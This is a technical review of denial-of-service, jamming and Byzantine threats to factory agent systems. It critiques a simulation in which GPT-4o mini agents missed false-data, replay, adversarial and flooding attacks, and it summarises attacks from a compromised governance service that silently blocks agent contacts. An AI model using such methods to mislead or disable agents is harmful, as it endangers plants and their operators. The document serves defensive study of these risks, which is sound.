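Shrestha and colleagues start their account of denial of service and jamming from the 2022 overview of consensus under attack by Ishii, Wang and Feng. Blocked or jammed channels keep the agents from sharing information and reaching consensus. The overview covers models of attackers with limited energy and the effects of attack frequency and duration, which are the limits used in the proofs described earlier. Shrestha and colleagues mention these models but do not explain that agents can still reach consensus when attacks stay within those limits.

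The review's source on flooding is a January 2025 preprint by Rashid and others, which lists probing, repudiation, flooding, impersonation and denial of service as attacks that multi-agent systems are very susceptible to. All five terms were already used for older kinds of agents, and the list does not show what flooding does to an agent that depends on a language model.

They also report, citing a 2024 article by Slimane and Alshammari, that losing one agent causes major problems for the system and exposes other agents. How far the harm spreads depends on how the agents are linked. In the plate-making example, losing the assembly agent would cut the other two off from each other only if they had no direct link.

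For 5G, the review relies on a 2023 article by Lin and others, which divides a smart factory's network into physical, network and application layers. The network layer faces a growing variety of threats, including distributed denial of service, malware and message interception. An attack on one network slice may also affect the others if the operator does not separate them properly, an effect that Abdulghaffar and Matrawy later measured.

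The evidence on delay comes from a 2023 article on formation control, in which machines keep set positions relative to each other. Aryankia and Selmic, who wrote it, aimed to design an algorithm that compensates for late messages. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the article mainly for the premise that delays occur and can affect availability. The article therefore supports the claim that the problem exists, but it is weak evidence of how serious the problem is in a factory.

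This part of the review also cites a 2020 article by Severson and others on false sensor data. False data can stop a plant, but the messages still arrive, so a defence against blocked links would not help.

The review cites nine works on denial of service and jamming. Three come from control theory, dated 2020, 2022 and 2023, and supply most of the material on blocked channels, jamming and delay. These three concern agents that exchange numbers, not written tasks. Only two of the nine works have agentic AI in their titles. This part of the review contains no outage measurements and describes no attack on a named plant.

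### Language-model agents in a simulated factory

For the simulation, Shrestha and colleagues built two versions of a smart-factory monitoring system. One used CrewAI, an open-source toolkit that gives each agent a role and a task. The other used LangFlow, a tool for assembling language-model programs on screen. The on-screen interface proved too limited, so they rebuilt that version in Python with LangFlow's libraries.

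Both versions received simulated readings of temperature, pressure, vibration and humidity. They sent the readings to GPT-4o mini, which Zhou and colleagues also tested, with instructions to summarise the conditions, judge whether the system was operating normally, and act automatically.

The CrewAI version had five agents. One monitored the sensors, one responded to dangerous readings, one simulated the attacks, one ran the attack detector, and one analysed the results. The LangFlow version was a simple chain that put sensor readings into a prompt, sent the prompt to the model, and output the model's decision.

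The detector was the discriminator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces imitation data and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell it from real data. The researchers trained the discriminator only on normal sensor data and used it to flag readings that differed too much from that baseline.

The 2025 review simulated distributed denial of service and three attacks that manipulate the agents' input. It did not simulate jamming. In false data injection, the attacker changes readings before they reach the agents. In a replay attack, the attacker resends old, genuine readings, for example a safe temperature to hide overheating. In an adversarial attack, the attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model misjudges it.

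The test had three phases. In the first, there were no attacks, and the detector correctly classified every reading as normal. In the second, the researchers launched the attacks with the detector switched off, and the language-model agents recognised none of them. In the third, the researchers repeated the attacks with the detector running.

| Score with the detector running | Meaning | CrewAI | LangFlow |
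|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attacks detected | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Precision | Share of alarms that were real attacks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | Share of all events classified correctly | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | Share of normal events that raised an alarm | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUC | Chance that an attack looks more suspicious than a normal event | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The detector missed half the attacks in CrewAI and more than half in LangFlow. Shrestha and colleagues conclude from its perfect precision in one place that it caught every attack, and in another that it caught most. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so a detector that raises one correct alarm and misses 99 attacks also has a precision of 1.00.

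The high AUC suggests that the detector's alarm threshold was too strict. AUC measures how well the detector ranks events by suspicion, regardless of the threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector would probably have caught more attacks but also raised some false alarms.

### How few events could produce these scores

The article appears not to state how many events the researchers simulated. The scores themselves show how small the number could have been. If there were no false alarms, then

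recall = detected attacks / all attacks

accuracy = (detected attacks + normal events) / all events

The smallest whole numbers that fit are these:

| | CrewAI | LangFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 1 | 3 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 4 |
| Normal events, all classified correctly | 1 | 3 |
| Total events | 3 | 10 |
| Recall | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

CrewAI's AUC of 0.95 could not have come from a sample of three events. AUC is the share of pairs of one attack and one normal event in which the attack gets the higher suspicion score, with ties counted as half. Two attacks and one normal event form only two pairs, which cannot give 0.95. The smallest CrewAI sample that fits all the reported scores has 12 events if ties are possible and 21 if they are not. For LangFlow, the minimums are 10 and 20.

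The scores would also fit thousands of events, so this arithmetic does not prove that the samples were small. But nobody can judge how reliable the scores are without knowing the number of events. If the detector caught three of seven attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 82 percent. The absence of false alarms would be equally uncertain. A detector that wrongly flags one in three normal readings would still raise no false alarms on three normal readings about 30 percent of the time.

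Shrestha and colleagues conclude that CrewAI outperformed LangFlow and attribute this to CrewAI's separate, specialised agents. With seven attacks, recalls of 0.43 and 0.50 would differ by half a detected attack.

The two versions were also tested on different mixtures of events. Their recall and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 67 percent of the events for CrewAI and 70 percent for LangFlow, a difference too large to be explained by rounding. Accuracy depends on this mixture. A program that labelled every event as an attack would have scored 0.67 for CrewAI, the same as the real detector, and 0.70 for LangFlow, compared with the detector's 0.60. Such a program would be useless in a working plant, where nearly all readings are normal.

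### Detection scores and claims about availability

The published scores combine all four types of attack, so they do not show whether the detector can recognise a flood. A recall of 0.50 could mean that the detector caught every flood and every false reading but missed the replays and adversarial inputs, or the reverse.

The detector may not be able to catch a flood of messages if it examines only the values of the readings, as the description suggests. If a temperature sensor normally reports 60 degrees once a second and an attacker sends the same reading 10,000 times a second, a detector that checks only values would pass every reading. The flood would show up only in the number and timing of the messages. Jamming would be even harder for it to detect, because no readings arrive for it to check.

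All the scores measure how well the system classified events, not how long the agents were unavailable, how late their decisions came, or how long they took to recover. The agents also called OpenAI's GPT-4o mini over a link that a flood could slow down, but Shrestha and colleagues report no response times for the model.

They nonetheless write that denial-of-service and jamming attacks "significantly compromised" the systems' availability, although the simulation included no jamming and the results contain no measure of availability. They also write that delays and the timing of attacks affected detection and response times, but do not report those times. In a separate table of threats, they note that the flooded CrewAI and LangFlow nodes crashed or became unresponsive, without giving the size of the flood or the length of the outage. The nodes may well have crashed, but the article gives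 too little detail for other researchers to check or repeat the observation.

A crash would also complicate the scores, because a crashed agent cannot classify anything. It is unclear whether the researchers counted such cases as missed attacks or left them out.

The simulation does point to a different threat to availability. The agents could shut the factory down automatically when a temperature exceeded its limit, so an attacker who injected one false high reading might stop production without flooding the network. The detector could prevent this, but the researchers note that it might also classify a genuine high temperature as an attack. If the agents then ignored the reading, the plant could keep overheating.

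The review recommends using the language model to explain alarms and leaving detection to other software. This fits its finding that GPT-4o mini alone recognised no attacks, but testing one small model with one prompt cannot show how well newer or larger models would do. The review also calls for tests with other models, toolkits and detectors, and with data from real plants.

### Remedies for floods and a missing one for lost contact

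To protect availability, Shrestha and colleagues propose redundancy, rate limits, and adaptive anomaly detection. For floods in particular, they suggest rate limits and tuned GAN filters at the inputs. Of these defenses, they tested only the anomaly detector.

Rate limits would help against long requests that occupy a language model, if the plant combines them with the cap on computation described earlier. They would not help against jamming, since a jammer sends no requests. They can also block messages from honest agents that resend them during an outage.

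Placing a neural network at every input to filter messages gives an attacker another queue to fill during a flood, because the filter has to examine the attacker's messages as well as the legitimate ones. A simple filter that counts messages per sender needs much less computation, and could discard most of a flood from a few sources before it reaches the neural network.

Of the three remedies, only redundancy could help a jammed agent, for example through a cable alongside a radio link. The article does not specify what should be duplicated, which matters because a backup link like those at the Polish wind and solar farms does not help if it leads to the same damaged device.

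The article's two summaries of threats and remedies do not include jamming. They also contain no advice for an agent that has lost contact, such as how long to wait, whether to finish its current task, or when to stop its machine. The closest passage is a general aim, taken from Lin and others, for factories to monitor their equipment and keep operating during an attack. The article also recommends human oversight, but an agent that has lost its network connection may not be able to reach a person.

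This gap matters more in the simulated design than it would in the plate-making plant, where a PLC keeps running the machine when the agent above it fails. In the simulation, a language-model agent replaces the PLC and triggers the safety responses. If a flood disabled that agent, the system might not respond to a dangerous temperature.

### Availability in other reviews

Other reviews of agent security differ in whether they treat denial of service as a separate threat. Owoputi and Ray (2022), in *Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems*, classified attacks on cooperating agents before language-model agents were common. Metin, Karaca and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, reviewed 30 studies of language-model agents from 2024 and 2025. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed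 threats to AI agents that act on physical processes, such as those in power grids and factories.

| Review | Denial of service as a separate threat | Closest it comes to a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Owoputi and Ray (2022) | Yes, one of four classes of attack | Trust ratings for other agents |
| Shrestha and colleagues (2025) | Yes, together with jamming, one of four groups | Redundancy, without details |
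| Metin and colleagues (2026) | No, absent from its four groups | Cleaning an agent's memory or restoring an earlier model |
| Hatami and colleagues (2026) | No, absent from its nine threat types | Moving to a safe state, listed as an open problem |

The oldest of the four, by Owoputi and Ray, gives the most precise account of denial of service. It separates flooding from logical attacks, which trick agents into useless tasks or endless loops. The 2025 contagious blocking attack on language-model agents closely fits the logical type. Owoputi and Ray define resilience as the ability to keep supplying services despite faults and attacks. However, the resilience methods they cover rely on reputation and trust ratings, which help an agent decide whose messages to believe. These ratings offer little help when no messages arrive, and might even lower the standing of an honest neighbour whose link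 is jammed.

Security measures can also introduce new points of failure. Owoputi and Ray describe a messaging system that issues certificates so agents can prove their identity. It has three possible points of failure: the broker, the master node and the certificate service. An attacker who floods the certificate service might stop agents from identifying themselves to each other, even if the links between them still work.

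Metin and colleagues sort threats by whether they target an agent's reasoning, tool use, memory, or interactions with other agents. Their search terms include "prompt injection", "backdoor attack" and "jailbreak", but no term for denial of service, delay or jamming. They also excluded work on agents without language models, which ruled out the consensus research. Shrestha and colleagues used broader criteria, and their review covers jamming mainly because it includes that older research.

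In the version of the NIST framework that Metin and colleagues adapted, the "recover" function means restoring a corrupted agent by removing false entries from its memory or returning to an earlier version of its model. They also propose Chaos Engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause controlled failures to find weaknesses. A plant could use it to test the effects of lost links, for example by disconnecting a station during a trial run. They also propose quarantining an infected agent immediately, but this reduces availability because the other agents can no longer work with it, just as if an attacker had jammed it.

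Hatami and colleagues treat denial of service as a traditional concern of research on physical systems and focus on newer threats, especially fake video, audio and sensor data. Their nine threat types include prompt injection, identity spoofing and manipulated sensors. They mention that signal interference can cause denial of service, and that delays in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, can exceed real-time limits.

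Hatami and colleagues give more attention to how defences might reduce availability. For example, a protective relay in a power grid may work in cycles of four milliseconds. One method of checking whether a recording is genuine, which uses traces of the grid's frequency, needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so it cannot run inside that control loop. They also warn that a security response, such as disconnecting a suspect agent from the machines it controls, must not create a dangerous physical state. They say it is still unsolved how an agent could recognise compromised inputs and move to a safe state without human help.

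## Detecting attacks and spreading control among agents, 2025 and 2026

Some defences against jamming and flooding restore communication, but detectors only report that it has failed. Researchers have also spread decisions over several agents or servers, so that an attacker who disables one does not stop the rest. This can restore service after some attacks, but the agents or servers have to vote, and an attacker can delay the votes.

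### Recognising a jammer from its effect on the channel

A Wi-Fi channel consists of many narrow frequencies called subcarriers. For each message, the receiver measures the strength and phase of every subcarrier, and these measurements are called channel state information. A jammer changes them by adding energy to the channel. Constant jamming raises the strength across all subcarriers, pulsed jamming produces regular bursts, and sweeping jamming produces a burst each time it crosses the channel. Bouferroum and colleagues built CITADEL to recognise these patterns. CITADEL uses radio measurements that ordinary Wi-Fi chips can already supply, whereas the GAN detector in the 2025 review analysed sensor readings.

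In CITADEL, a very small neural network on each sensor examines the last 32 packets, which cover about eight seconds. If they look suspicious, larger models on a nearby computer classify them as normal traffic or as constant, sweeping or pulsed jamming.

A classifier trained on only three types of jamming assigns any new type to one of its existing classes. CITADEL therefore also computes three scores for how badly a pattern fits its training data. The first is based on the classifier's confidence, and the second on the distance between the pattern and typical examples of each class. For the third, a model rebuilds the pattern from what it has learned about known ones, and CITADEL checks how much the classification changes. Rebuilding makes an unfamiliar pattern more like a familiar one, so a large change suggests that the pattern is new. If the average of the three scores is too high, CITADEL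 reports an unknown attack. The researchers set the thresholds without examples of the new types.

They tested the system with five cheap microcontrollers as sensors, one programmable radio as the jammer, and an access point 15 metres away. They trained it on 18 combinations of timing, waveform and power, and kept 15 others out of training.

| Traffic | Result |
|---|---|
| 18 known jamming scenarios | 100% detected |
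| 15 unseen jamming scenarios | 97.1% reported as an unknown type |
| Normal traffic | 0.4% raised a false alarm |

CITADEL raised an alarm for more of the new jamming than the 97.1 percent suggests, because it classified most of the rest as a known type of jamming, which also triggers an alarm. It classified an average of about 0.3 percent of the new jamming as normal traffic across the 15 scenarios, nearly all of it in one scenario with intermittent bursts. When the researchers rebuilt JamShield to use the same measurements, it detected 99.1 percent of the known attacks but only 44.8 percent of the new ones.

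False alarms could still be a nuisance. Each sensor produces about four overlapping windows a second, or 345,600 a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent would mean nearly 1,400 false alarms a day. One disturbance, such as a person walking past, can affect many consecutive windows, so the number of separate incidents would be much smaller.

The researchers ran all the tests in a laboratory with one model of jammer, and they expect the thresholds will need recalibrating at every new site.

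### What an alarm does for a jammed agent

CITADEL detects jamming but does not restore the link, and Bouferroum and colleagues did not connect its classification to a remedy such as randomised transmission. CITADEL also monitors only one channel, so an agent cannot use it to check whether another channel is clear.

The researchers left out jamming strong enough to destroy the link, because losing the link makes the jamming obvious. An agent would notice the silence, but it could not tell from silence alone whether the cause was a jammer or a flat battery. CITADEL also needs incoming packets to measure, and a completely jammed receiver gets none. In the test bed, the sensors sent their measurements to the larger models over the same Wi-Fi network, so a strong jammer could block the alarm along with the data.

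The researchers also warn that CITADEL may miss bursts shorter than 100 milliseconds, because they may not distort an eight-second window enough to trigger an alarm. The simulated jammer that pushed the microgrid away from 48 volts sent one short packet every 25 milliseconds. A regular series like this might leave a clearer trace than a single burst, but nobody has tested CITADEL against it.

An attacker can also try to shape the interference so that it looks normal. With the strongest published method of doing this, at moderate strength, the full detection system missed an average of 4.2 percent of attack windows, and 16.3 percent for sweeping jamming. The researchers altered recorded measurements on a computer and did not transmit the altered signals, which would be harder to do precisely.

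### Gateways that vote on threats

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT* (Singh, Roy and Agrawal, 2026) describes a group of agents that detect flooding attacks and cut off the source to restore service, without a central controller. The agents, which are not language models, run on edge gateways, small computers that connect groups of machines to the rest of the network. Each agent combines a statistical check, a small neural network and a list of 1,247 known attack patterns into a threat score between 0 and 1.

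An agent whose score exceeds 0.45 sends its evidence to the other agents and waits half a millisecond for their scores. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to agents that are close to the threat and have a good record. If the average exceeds 0.75 and enough agents have replied, all of them quarantine the suspect device by changing their firewall rules.

Suppose a plant has four gateways, and three scores arrive in time. A nearby agent with weight 1 gives 0.9, a second with weight 0.9 gives 0.8, and a distant one with weight 0.4 gives 0.3. The weighted average is (0.90 + 0.72 + 0.12) / 2.3, or 0.76, which is just enough for a quarantine. A plain average would be 0.67, which is too low. Four gateways need at least three replies, so if one of these scores had arrived late, the agents would not have acted, whatever the other two scores were.

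The test bed had 25 gateways and 2,000 emulated devices on a fast wired network. The average response time was 0.85 milliseconds, compared with 850 milliseconds for a cloud-based system. Singh and colleagues define response time as starting when the attack begins, but their statistical check covers a 60-second window. The 0.85 milliseconds may therefore include only the vote and quarantine after the first suspicion.

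With 2,000 devices, the agents classified 97.3 percent of events correctly and flagged 3.8 percent of legitimate traffic as malicious. They detected 96 percent of distributed denial-of-service attacks and 87 percent of attacks of a new kind. In a separate test, the researchers made some agents malicious.

| Malicious agents | Accuracy | Legitimate traffic flagged | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
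| 0% | 98.8% | 1.8% | 0.85 ms |
| 30% | 95.4% | 4.8% | 1.18 ms |
| 40% | 89.2% | 9.5% | 1.45 ms |

The malicious agents voted at random, so their votes partly cancelled out. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that agents that behave well until a critical moment and then vote together could do more damage.

### Delayed votes and silent gateways

In these tests, the researchers used software to add delays of up to 100 milliseconds and packet loss of up to 5 percent, but they did not jam or flood the links between the agents. Floods were among the attacks the agents had to recognise in other devices' traffic, and the threat model excludes attacks that disconnect the network entirely.

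Singh and colleagues report an average response time of 4.2 milliseconds and a drop in accuracy of 1.8 percentage points with 50 milliseconds of added delay and 2 percent loss. A vote needs a request and a reply, so it cannot finish in 4.2 milliseconds if each message takes 50, and no reply would arrive within the half-millisecond limit. Perhaps the added delay did not apply to the votes, or the agents often acted without them. They do not explain the response time, so it is poor evidence that voting works on a slow network.

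Their rule for the minimum number of replies is

replies needed = (n + f + 1) / 2, rounded up

where n is the number of agents and f the number that may be malicious. For 25 agents, f is 8, and 17 must reply. An attacker who delays nine gateways by more than half a millisecond can therefore prevent every quarantine. If eight malicious agents simply stay silent, the attacker needs to jam only one honest gateway. Agents that vote at random, like those in the test, still help to reach the minimum.

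During a network partition, the agents protect their own groups of devices independently and resume voting when the network reconnects. In a test without voting, accuracy was 88.7 percent, about ten points below the full system's. Singh and colleagues do not say how an agent decides that it is in a partition and may act alone.

A quarantine can restore service when the flood comes from a few devices behind the gateways. It cannot stop a jammer, because a firewall does not block radio interference. It also cuts the suspect device off from the plant, so if the flood comes from a hijacked PLC, the orchestrator can no longer reach that PLC.

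### A service that decides which agents may talk

Some systems for governing agents rely on one service to authorise contacts between them, such as the Provider in *SAGA* (2025). An agent that wants to contact another asks the Provider, which checks the other agent's contact policy and returns an address and a one-time key. The two agents use the key to set up a token, and can then communicate without the Provider until the token expires.

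If the Provider fails, contacts therefore lapse gradually. If tokens last an hour and expire at evenly spread times, a quarter of the contacts would lapse during a 15-minute outage, and no agent could set up a new one. A plant could make tokens last longer to survive longer outages, but a token that the owner wants to cancel would also stay valid for longer.

A compromised Provider is worse, because the attacker can choose which agents to cut off. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) carried out 16 attacks from a compromised Provider. Five blocked contacts that the agents' policies allowed, for example by falsifying the access check. The attacker does not need to flood or jam the network, and to the agents the refusal looks like an ordinary decision.

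The 2025 design suggests copying the Provider to several servers, or replicas, which protects it against crashes but not against a compromised replica that sends false information. Laws and colleagues therefore designed SAGA-BFT, which uses Byzantine fault tolerance (BFT) to keep the service working correctly even if some replicas behave arbitrarily.

### Why one liar takes four replicas

The method goes back to Castro and Liskov, who in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* describe a replication algorithm that remains safe on networks such as the Internet, where messages can take any amount of time. Course notes, the University of Maryland's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerence (Castro and Liskov)*, derive the number of replicas in three steps:

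1. Of n replicas, f may be faulty and never reply, so the service must be able to decide after n − f replies.
2. The f replicas that did not reply may be honest but slow. In that case, up to f of the replies that did arrive may be false.
3. The honest replies, at least n − 2f, must outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f > f. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is n = 3f + 1.

To tolerate one faulty replica, the service needs four replicas and must wait for replies from three. With three replicas, it could wait for only two replies, and if one were false, there would be no way to tell which.

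*Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) gives the general conditions for a quorum, a group of replicas large enough to decide. Any two quorums must share at least one correct replica, so that they cannot make contradictory decisions. At least one quorum must also remain when all the faulty replicas are gone. With 3f + 1 replicas, of which at most f are faulty, and quorums of 2f + 1, any two quorums share at least f + 1 replicas, so at least one shared replica is correct. If f replicas are gone, the remaining 2f + 1 form exactly one quorum.

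### When jamming hides honest replicas

The other replicas cannot distinguish a jammed replica from a faulty one that stays silent. Both use up the same allowance, f.

| Faulty replicas tolerated (f) | Total replicas | Replies needed | Replicas a jammer must cut off if all are honest | Honest replicas it must cut off if f others are compromised and silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
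| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If too few replicas can communicate, the service stops authorising contacts but does not issue false authorisations. University of Washington lecture slides on Castro and Liskov's method describe a similar goal, in which the service should remain correct with up to f faulty servers but is guaranteed to make progress only while messages arrive in time.

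The extra replica can reduce availability when nobody has compromised the service. Suppose each replica is unreachable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. A design that tolerates one crashed replica needs two of its three replicas and is available 99.3 percent of the time. A design that tolerates one replica sending false messages needs three of four and is available 98.6 percent of the time. A single server would be available 95 percent of the time. In a plant, the losses are unlikely to be independent if the replicas share a switch or an access point. In one of their tests, Laws and colleagues assumed that all database replicas were on the same local network, where one flood could reach them all.

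Attackers can also target the leader, the replica that proposes each decision. *OrbitBFT* (2026), a design for groups of satellites, passes leadership from one replica to the next in a fixed order, as is common. A replica that gets no result before its timeout asks for a new leader, and the leader changes once 2f + 1 replicas have asked. Changing the leader therefore requires as many reachable replicas as an ordinary decision. A jammer that knows the order could block only the current leader, switch to the next one after each change, and perhaps prevent any decision even though most replicas can always communicate. A random order would keep the jammer from knowing the next leader in advance.

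### The price of voting

In a simple design that tolerates crashes, the leader sends each decision to the other replicas and collects their answers, which takes 12 messages for seven replicas. In a protocol that tolerates replicas sending false messages, every replica usually has to receive a message from every other replica. One such round takes 12 messages for four replicas, 42 for seven and 90 for ten, and a decision may need several rounds.

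Laws and colleagues found that SAGA-BFT's throughput for the most common requests was only about 1 percent of the original system's. They replicated only the database in this test, so the full design would probably be slower, although a purpose-built protocol might be faster than the general one they used. With the parts of the system spread over several continents, authorising a contact took about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.3. The added delay would matter little to agents that then spent 8 to 34 seconds on language-model calls.

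The loss of capacity matters more during a flood. If the original Provider could handle 10,000 requests a minute, the replicated one could handle about 100, so an attacker could fill its queue with one hundredth of the traffic. SAGA-BFT is therefore much easier to flood, although it removes a weak point that intruders could exploit.

Laws and colleagues also tested two ways to detect a compromised Provider with less overhead. Monitoring compares the requests the Provider receives with the changes in its database, and the system retained about 95 percent of its original capacity. Auditing sends test requests with known correct answers, and the system retained about 85 percent. In their example, an auditor makes three useful checks every 15 seconds, and the Provider misbehaves on 30 percent of requests. The chance of catching it in one cycle is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent, so detection takes 23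 seconds on average. If it misbehaves on only 1 percent of requests, detection takes more than eight minutes on average. An attacker who blocks only one important contact might never affect a test request.

Neither option restores a blocked contact. An operator who knows about the compromise can restart the affected component from a trusted copy while users pause their agents. The researchers also suggest a hybrid in which only the most sensitive agents use a fully replicated Provider. When one Provider in ten was fully replicated, the average delay was about 0.6 seconds, but the sensitive agents would still wait about 2.5 seconds.

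### Defences that block legitimate agents

A false alarm from CITADEL takes up someone's attention, but one that triggers a quarantine cuts off a healthy machine. If the gateways in Singh and colleagues' test flagged 3.8 percent of harmless events, they would raise 38 false alarms in a shift with 1,000 such events. Singh and colleagues describe no automatic procedure for readmitting a device. In their threat model, the attacker can also send messages that seem to come from legitimate devices. An attacker who imitated a healthy PLC might persuade honest agents to vote unanimously to cut that PLC off.

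Bot filters create a similar problem because they look for automated traffic, which legitimate agents also produce. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellicise Wireless Networks Meet Agentic AI*, list this among the threats to agents. They also warn that an attacker can exhaust monitoring resources with a flood of unimportant audit events. They give no measurements for either threat.

Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, had an outage in November 2025 that did not involve an attack. Its network failed after a change in database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot filter (Cloudflare, 2025). According to the trade publication Computer Weekly, the filter uses machine learning to score every request, and customers use the scores to admit or refuse automated visitors. ilert writes that newer servers returned errors, while older ones gave requests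 a score of zero, so customers' rules blocked legitimate traffic. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes reported that the outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic. A factory whose agents use a model hosted by either company could lose access to it this way even if the factory's own network is working.

### Rate limits and urgent messages

A common kind of rate limit gives each sender an allowance that refills at r messages a second and can hold at most b, so that in any period of length T

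messages admitted ≤ b + r · T

This limit has the same form as the limit on the number of jamming bursts in the proofs. Suppose the example plant's broker handles 100 messages a second for 20 senders. If each sender may send four messages a second, the long-run load cannot exceed 80 messages a second, even if an attacker controls every sender. At that load, the earlier queue formula gives a mean delay of 50 milliseconds, apart from short bursts.

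The rate limit holds back messages in an emergency as well as in an attack. Suppose a station agent may send one message a second and can save up unused allowance for ten. If a conveyor fault triggers 40 alarms at once when the full allowance is available, ten get through immediately and the last arrives 30 seconds later. If the broker discards the excess instead of delaying it, 30 alarms are lost.

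SAGA's limits on keys and contacts have a similar effect. If jamming destroys the Provider's reply, an agent may use up a key without making contact. Once the quota runs out, the owner has to supply more keys or reset the counter, which is slow if the fault happens at night.

A separate allowance for urgent messages avoids some of these delays. It needs its own cap because an attacker can label a flood of messages as urgent. It must also apply to verified senders, because an attacker who can invent identities gets a new allowance with each one. A compromised Provider could admit invented identities by skipping SAGA's check that a real person stands behind every agent. Even a well-designed limit can briefly delay an emergency stop, which is another reason to leave the stop to the separate safety system.

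## What agents do when contact is lost, and the fallback designs of 2025 and 2026

A station agent must still control its machine when it loses contact with the orchestrator or its language model, so its designers have to choose a fallback in advance. The right choice depends on what the agent can still do by itself and how the machine behaves without correction.

### Seven things an agent can do

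The table lists the options in order of how much they let the agent react to events, starting with the most. Handing over to a person comes last because the agent then does nothing, even though a person may be a better judge than any model.

| Fallback | When it is safe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a local model | The model has passed tests on the same tasks, and other software checks its commands | It makes worse decisions and nobody notices |
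| Switch to fixed rules | The designers foresaw the situation | The rules don't fit an unusual fault |
| Follow a stored plan or prediction | The plant behaves as predicted | The plan goes out of date |
| Hold the last command | The process changes slowly | The process drifts out of its limits |
| Apply no control until contact returns | The machine settles when left alone | The machine coasts or drifts |
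| Stop safely | Stopping harms nothing | The stopped machine blocks others |
| Hand over to a person | The process can wait for someone to arrive | Too few people, or no working screen |

An agent can also use several of these fallbacks in turn. It might hold the last command for two seconds, follow fixed rules for the next ten minutes, and then stop.

To cover short gaps in contact, a remote controller can send a series of commands for the near future with every message, and the machine works through them if the next message fails to arrive. Twenty commands at intervals of 10 milliseconds cover a gap of 200 milliseconds. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a review of control systems that do part of their computing in the cloud, lists such buffers among the ways to protect availability. The controller computes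 the stored commands on the assumption that nothing unexpected happens, so they suit a robot arm in a closed cell better than one that works beside people.

An agent that loses contact can safely hold its last command for at most the remaining margin divided by the fastest possible drift. If a tank has room for another 300 litres and fills at most 2 litres a second faster than it drains, the valve can stay where it is for 150 seconds. That is long enough if the plant has designed its links for a longest wait of 21 seconds between messages, as in one of the jamming patterns described earlier. With room for only 30 litres, the tank could overflow after 15 seconds, before the next guaranteed message.

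Suspending control during an outage stops some machines but not others. *Control protocol design for group consensus in heterogeneous multi-agent systems* (Zhong, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that suspend control while an attack blocks communication and resume it when contact returns. Some of these agents stand still without a command because commands set their speed, while others keep moving at their last speed because commands set their acceleration. A cart of the second kind moving at one metre per second travels three metres during a three-second outage. Outside disturbances continue to push both kinds.

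Zhong and colleagues derived conditions under which such agents still reach agreement within their subgroups. The conditions relate the longest tolerable delay to the links between the agents, the attack pattern and the size of the disturbances. The researchers tested the result only in numerical simulations. Their agents act on a signal that shows whether communication is available, whereas a real agent has to infer this from missing replies and would react later.

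Handing over to a person takes time and staff. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture for running agents from different suppliers under common rules, in which the system has to schedule human reviewers' workload and response time as resources. If five stations lose contact at once and two operators need four minutes for each, the fifth station waits eight minutes before anyone looks at it. If the outage also cuts off the control room's screens, the wait is longer because operators have to walk to each machine.

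### A belt that should stop and a pump that must not

In the example plant, the conveyor belt should stop if the assembly agent no longer reports, because the belt then has no signal showing whether a plate is still under the gripper, and the next plate may hit it. Stopping loses some production, but the belt is easy to restart.

A pump that cools a chemical reactor should keep running when the network fails, because the reaction goes on producing heat. If the pump stopped, the temperature would rise until the reactor was damaged or worse. Holding the last command could also be dangerous. If the pump normally runs at 40 to 70 percent of full speed and the link fails when it is at 40, the flow may be too low a few minutes later. A better fallback is a fixed rule that sets the pump to full speed, which wastes electricity but covers the highest heat load.

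The reactor can still stop, but its parts must shut down in the right order. The local controller first closes the chemical supply, then waits for the reaction to die down, and switches off the pump last. This sequence has to work without a network, so it belongs in the PLC or the safety system. A language-model agent that depends on a remote server cannot guarantee that it will run.

Designers also need to ask what a stopped machine would block, as the stalled Waymo cars in San Francisco showed.

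### Acting or waiting on both sides of a partition

Agents on the two sides of a network partition can each follow their rules and still make conflicting decisions. Suppose the plant adds a second production line, and both lines take wooden blocks from a single store. The network splits when 60 blocks remain. The first line's agent accepts an order for 40 blocks, and the second line's agent accepts one for 30. Either order could be filled alone, but together they need 70 blocks.

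The agents can avoid the clash by accepting no orders until the link returns, but both lines then stand idle even though the store holds enough blocks for either order. If they keep accepting orders without each other's consent, they risk a conflict. Designers of distributed databases face the same choice between consistency and availability during a network partition.

Limits agreed in advance make the choice less severe. If each line may take up to 30 blocks during a partition, the two can never take more than 60, even without communicating. The second line fills its order, but the first has to stop at 30. It would have to stop there even if the second line had no orders and left its share unused.

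Sharma and Shah turn this idea into a general rule for agents that pass on authority. A child here is an agent that receives a task from another, its parent. The child may not have more permissions, a wider scope or a later expiry than the parent. The budgets also have to satisfy

sum of the budgets of all children working at once ≤ budget the parent has left

The system must update the parent's budget in a single step for each child, because two simultaneous grants could otherwise spend the same blocks twice. A partition after the grants then cannot cause overspending.

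### Permissions that expire

Some things cannot be divided the way blocks can. For example, only one agent at a time can safely control the belt. In such cases, the orchestrator can issue a permission that expires, called a lease.

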